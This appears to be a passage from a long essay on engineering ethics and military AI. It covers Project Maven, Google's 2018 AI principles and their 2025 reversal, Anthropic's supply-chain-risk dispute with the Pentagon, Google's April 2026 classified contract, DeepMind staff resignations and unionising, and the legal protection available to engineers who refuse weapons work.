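Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey, who had both sat on the IEEE weapons committee, signed the ICRAC letter, so at least two supporters knew the argument about codes very well. The ACM code of 1992 was still in force that spring, and its rule against harm, read literally, would have supported the protesters' case. They probably left the codes out because Pichai had no obligations to IEEE or ACM but did have to worry about losing engineers.

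### Would the committee's rule have stopped Maven?

If IEEE had adopted the committee's proposals in full, a Google engineer who belonged to IEEE could probably still have stayed on Project Maven. Maven's software found objects, and people decided whether to attack them. The engineer would therefore have been contributing to human decisions, which the committee said "may" justify the work.

The committee's other duties would have caused more trouble. Members were supposed to find out who was paying for the technology and what it was for, which was difficult while Google was working through a contractor. They also had to consider foreseeable misuse. The academics argued that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce human review, and that the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board armed drones. They wrote that it was "just a short step" from there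 to drones that kill without supervision. Whether the draft gave an engineer a reason to refuse depended on whether the engineer believed this forecast or Cukor's assurance.

Later events partly support the academics. According to Kraus, one officer using Maven described agreeing with its conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A human still approved each one, so Maven had not become an autonomous weapon, but the IEEE committee had worried about this kind of nominal approval. The engineers who trained the early networks could not have known how quickly an officer would approve Maven's conclusions several years later.

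The Google employees objected to helping with surveillance and drone strikes, even if a person gave the order to fire, so a rule confined to autonomous weapons misses much of what they opposed. The July pledge and the assurance that ended the KAIST boycott are also confined to autonomous weapons. A code could instead cover all software that finds targets, but it would then forbid work that might help an analyst notice a child near a target.

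### How many researchers agreed

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so fewer than one in twenty signed the Maven letter. The signatures alone are weak evidence of what the rest thought, because some who agreed with the letter may have feared for their careers, and many others had no strong view.

Surveys from the next few years give a better idea of researchers' views. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, found strong opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons but much less to other military uses of AI.

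Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in 2020 that most of the AI professionals it surveyed in American industry did not object to work funded by the Defense Department. People who dislike the Pentagon may have been less likely to answer a survey about it. But the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, similarly found in 2022 that engineers were comfortable with many military uses of AI, though less comfortable with lethal ones.

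These surveys predate today's AI systems, and the two earlier ones also predate the full-scale war in Ukraine, so they describe opinion around the time of the protest better than opinion now. They suggest that the July pledge was close to mainstream opinion among researchers, but that the demand that Google never build warfare technology was not. If IEEE had asked its members, it could probably have found wide support for a rule against autonomous weapons that target people. However, researchers who strongly disapprove of such work in a survey might still accept a well-paid assignment.

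### Leaving the work to others

Critics of the protest argued that Google's withdrawal would not stop the military from using AI and might leave it with worse tools. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul, in which the military had not used Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have been alive if the effort to use AI on drone video had not been delayed, and he blamed Google's resistance.

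The employees had already addressed part of this argument in 2018, when they wrote that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon didn't make the work any less risky for Google, and that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". This is a good answer to the claim that an engineer may do anything a competitor would do, but it doesn't address the claim that civilians will die if the better engineers leave. On that point, a Google engineer who had opposed Maven told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how."

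The Kabul accusation is weak on the available evidence. The military kept using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work. Nobody has shown that a version with Google's continued help would have been ready for that drone by August 2021, or that it would have recognised the civilians in time. The same history is awkward for the protesters, because their victory took Google's engineers off the project but left the military with the algorithms those engineers had built.

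## Company rules and employee refusals since 2018

The employees who protested against Maven had asked Google for a written policy on military work, and Google published one on 7 June 2018. The policy set out for all employees, including those who belonged to no professional body, what the company would not build. Like Clearpath's pledge, it meant that engineers did not have to refuse forbidden work themselves, but Google wrote the policy, interpreted it and could withdraw it.

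### Google's principles of 2018

Google listed four kinds of application for which it would not design or deploy AI. One was weapons and any other technology that serves mainly to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. This ban went further than the IEEE committee's proposals because it made no exception for weapons with a human in charge of each attack. Google also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", technologies whose purpose went against international law and human rights, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. It would weigh benefits against risks only under the rule on overall harm, accepting a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it.

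Google still allowed military work, naming cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue as areas where it would continue. On the same day, Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, promised not to support AI for "weaponized systems" but said Google would honour the Maven contract. She did not say whether the new rule would have forbidden Maven. Google could have argued either way, because software that finds objects for an analyst may help to kill people without having that as its principal purpose. The principles gave nobody outside the company a say in such cases.

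They led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an account by a research scientist who resigned from the company's AI laboratory.

### The removal of the weapons ban

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated accepted norms. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) reports that the company instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. After the change, engineers could no longer cite a promise by Google never to make a particular type of product.

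Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was under way, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing led some people to suspect political pressure, but it is not proof of it.

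Hassabis later told an interviewer that the principles hadn't changed, because Google still had to find that a project's benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. He was right that the 2018 text included that test, but it also banned weapons regardless of their benefits. Turner replies that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Professional codes have the same advantage when they contain a definite rule, and unlike Google's principles they don't depend on one company's commercial position.

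### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred the military from using its Claude models to wage "lethal autonomous warfare" or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Because no treaty bans autonomous weapons, replacing Anthropic's terms with this wording would leave almost no limit on their use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion, reports that Hegseth gave the company from 24 to 27 February to accept the change.

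On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the company's models be used in fully autonomous weapons. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argued that today's models are "simply not reliable enough". But he also wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable, and called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital. His position is closer to that of George Lucas, who asked for proof of reliability, than to that of the IEEE committee, which objected on principle to autonomous weapons that target people.

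Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although the Pentagon could simply have bought from another company. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied that label to an American company. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The department argued that it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, S&P Global reported from a hearing in March. In May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), it added that Anthropic might cut off service at any time because of its "ideological" views. This argument has some force, since commanders can't renegotiate a contract during an operation and voters have no control over a company's executives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc,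 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation then under way overseas.

The IEEE committee wanted "artifacts and agents" to meet the same values as the people who made them. A model that won't perform certain tasks comes closer to that goal than anything a professional body has achieved, but in this case the limit counted against the model's maker.

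Anthropic challenged the government under two different laws and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic despite its professed fears about the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her order leaves the military free to choose another supplier.

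On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The ruling left in place a ban on the military and its contractors using Claude in the department's systems. Anthropic kept its rule but could no longer apply it to the Pentagon, whose other suppliers had accepted broader terms.

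### Google's contract of April 2026

More than 900 Google employees had said publicly that they wanted their company to stand with Anthropic. About 250 employees signed a petition, organised by Turner, asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a signer of the 2018 pledge, to stop any deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In March Dean joined other AI professionals in a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google did not file one.

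In late April more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work for the Pentagon. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. The letter was better suited to the problem than the Maven letter. The employees argued that Google's own representatives couldn't know how the military was using the technology on a classified network, so any promise about its use wouldn't mean much.

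Google signed the contract the same day, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The deal allows "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the AI is not intended, and should not be used, for "autonomous weapons (including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google gets no right to control or veto lawful government operational decisions. It must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The full terms are classified. These details come from a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify. A source did confirm the "all lawful use" standard to Axios, according to *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

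If the reported wording is accurate, it restrains the Pentagon very little. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that "should not be used for" signals disapproval but wouldn't make such use a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The IEEE committee's standard of meaningful human control would have required this.

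Google defended the deal, saying it provided access to its commercial models on standard industry terms. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, it called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security". It also said it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon wanted the deal partly so that it would no longer rely on a single supplier. By 1 May it had announced agreements with eight companies.

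Google's internal review still had some effect. Tom's Hardware reports that in February the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. This was recognisably a weapons project, which gave reviewers something specific to reject. Under the April contract, however, the military can put Gemini, Google's main AI model, to new uses without asking Google to review each one.

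The contract also raised the question of whether signers at Google were keeping the 2018 pledge, which Hassabis had signed too. Turner argues that signers who stayed at Google should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, renounce it, or leave. They could answer that nobody has shown Gemini controlling an autonomous weapon, and that allowing a use is different from supporting it. But they had given up the means of finding out whether Gemini was being used that way. Dean left in August to start a company. Turner credits him with honouring the pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure with the contract.

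### A union and the October resignations

On 5 May, staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, for about 1,000 employees. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98 per cent of the CWU members who voted supported the bid, though the wider staff had not voted. Those behind the bid wanted Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel, restore the 2018 ban, set up an independent ethics body and give individuals the right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

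That last demand is the closest anyone at a major AI company has come to the recourse the IEEE committee called for, and it is addressed to the employer, which has the power to grant it. Google replied that the request was at an early stage and that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees". Hassabis had already expressed doubts about ethics boards. In a passage Turner quotes from a book on DeepMind, he says such a board would probably fail at the critical moment, and that having a seat at the table and earning trust works better. Turner asks what that seat had achieved, given the terms of the April contract.

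Under British law, a public body can compel an employer that refuses to recognise a union to bargain with it, but only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would therefore not have to negotiate with the union over employees' moral objections to their work.

Several researchers resigned instead. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity through power grids. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she began to question her role after learning about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October because she no longer wanted to work for a company that would help kill people or build technology that "automatically makes it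 easier to escalate the brutality of war". In her farewell letter, she also called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea".

Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who left DeepMind earlier that month, was more concerned with oversight. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have little visibility into how the Pentagon used its AI and no right to veto those uses, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Google responded that it reviews all public-sector contracts under a consistent process, gives employees channels for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation.

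The resignations have not changed the contract. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that early-career workers could fill the vacant posts. Current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. The Pentagon also had other suppliers by then, so employees' threats to leave Google put less pressure on the military than the Maven protest had.

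### What protects an engineer who refuses

In the United States, an engineer who refuses lawful weapons work has little protection. Nearly every state lets employers dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Most state courts make an exception for dismissals that violate a clear public policy, and in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's supreme court accepted that a professional code of ethics may sometimes express such a policy. The doctor who brought the case had objected to research on a drug that contained saccharin, and she lost because she could cite no clear rule against the research. An IEEE member who refused to work on a drone would have the same problem. In California, where Google has its headquarters, courts look for the policy in constitutions, statutes and regulations, so a private body's code would not be enough by itself.

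Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking or danger. Federal law covers employees of defence contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about legal violations, gross waste or a specific danger to public safety. California also protects workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Neither law protects an employee who objects to a lawful contract on moral grounds. In 2025 California added protection for some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of such risks excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

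Religious objectors have a somewhat stronger position. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit an Indiana foundry after his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not deny him unemployment benefits, but the ruling did not give him back a job outside weapons production.

British employees can generally claim unfair dismissal after two years in a job, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. A tribunal may still find it fair to dismiss someone who refused a lawful and reasonable instruction. A professional code has no legal force of its own there, but it could help an engineer argue that the instruction was unreasonable. Equality law protects serious philosophical beliefs, which could include pacifism, but it doesn't excuse believers from every duty. Lillian Ladele, a London registrar who refused on religious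 grounds to conduct civil partnerships, lost her case.

Britain also protects whistleblowers from their first day at work if they reveal crimes, breaches of legal obligations or dangers to health and safety, and an employer can't remove that right by contract. This matters at Google, where Liguori says her contract forbids her to criticise the company "for the duration of my life". But someone who goes to the press must meet stricter conditions, and moral objections to a lawful contract don't count as whistleblowing.

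Employees who protest at work risk more than those who quietly ask for another assignment. In April 2024 Google staff occupied company offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google shares with Amazon. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all, saying the protesters had disrupted colleagues' work. The organisers said some of those dismissed had not taken part. Dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right of American employees to act together over their working conditions. A protest over an employer's choice of customer does not clearly fall under that right.

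Microsoft acted against a much milder protest that October. Hossam Nasr, an engineer who had helped organise opposition to the company's work for the Israeli military, held a vigil on Microsoft's campus for people killed in Gaza. He told In These Times, in *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, that Microsoft dismissed him by telephone the next day. These people lost their jobs for protesting, so their cases don't show what happens to an engineer who simply declines a task. The dismissals do give colleagues a reason to keep quiet, and Google employees told the BBC that fear of retaliation had kept people from speaking up.

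### One model for power grids and armies

Under the committee's draft, engineers were to find out what their technology was for. Liguori could have answered easily, because her project was meant to move electricity more efficiently. It would have satisfied the IEEE code, the ACM code and the committee's proposals. She left because of what the rest of the company did, which isn't addressed by a code that covers only a member's own contribution.

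An engineer who trains a general-purpose model such as Gemini can't answer so simply, because the same model may help a hospital write letters and an army plan strikes, and customers decide on most of its uses after delivery. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude supported target selection in Maven, which the data company Palantir now sells, during the war with Iran in 2026. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons didn't prohibit this use as long as people made the decisions.

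Google's old ban might not have stopped the April contract. It applied to technologies whose principal purpose or implementation was to injure people, which does not describe Gemini as a whole. In 2018 Google also said it would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or custom solutions, and Greene warned that the company could not control all later uses. The DeepMind staff who want the 2018 wording back would therefore need to add wording about general-purpose models, or Google could restore the ban and keep the contract.

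The foreseeability test that the IEEE committee relied on doesn't distinguish the cases either. Everyone working on Gemini has been able to foresee military use since April 2026. If that made the work unethical, a code would also forbid members to improve the model for hospitals. Otherwise, the code would have no effect on the people who contribute most to the model's abilities.

A code could instead apply to the people who adapt the model to a military use. Some may adjust its safety filters, which Google reportedly agreed to help do for the government. Others may connect a model to a targeting system or test it on a drone. These people have specific assignments and know much more about the purpose than those who trained the model. But secrecy can hide the purpose even from them, and a customer with capable staff can adapt the model without them.

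Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would have required human control over each use of force, even where Google's model was only one component in a chain of targeting software. A neutral auditor would have checked compliance, and Google could still have worked on missile defence and logistics. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never told Turner what they thought of it. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms, but says that Google could then have walked away from the contract.
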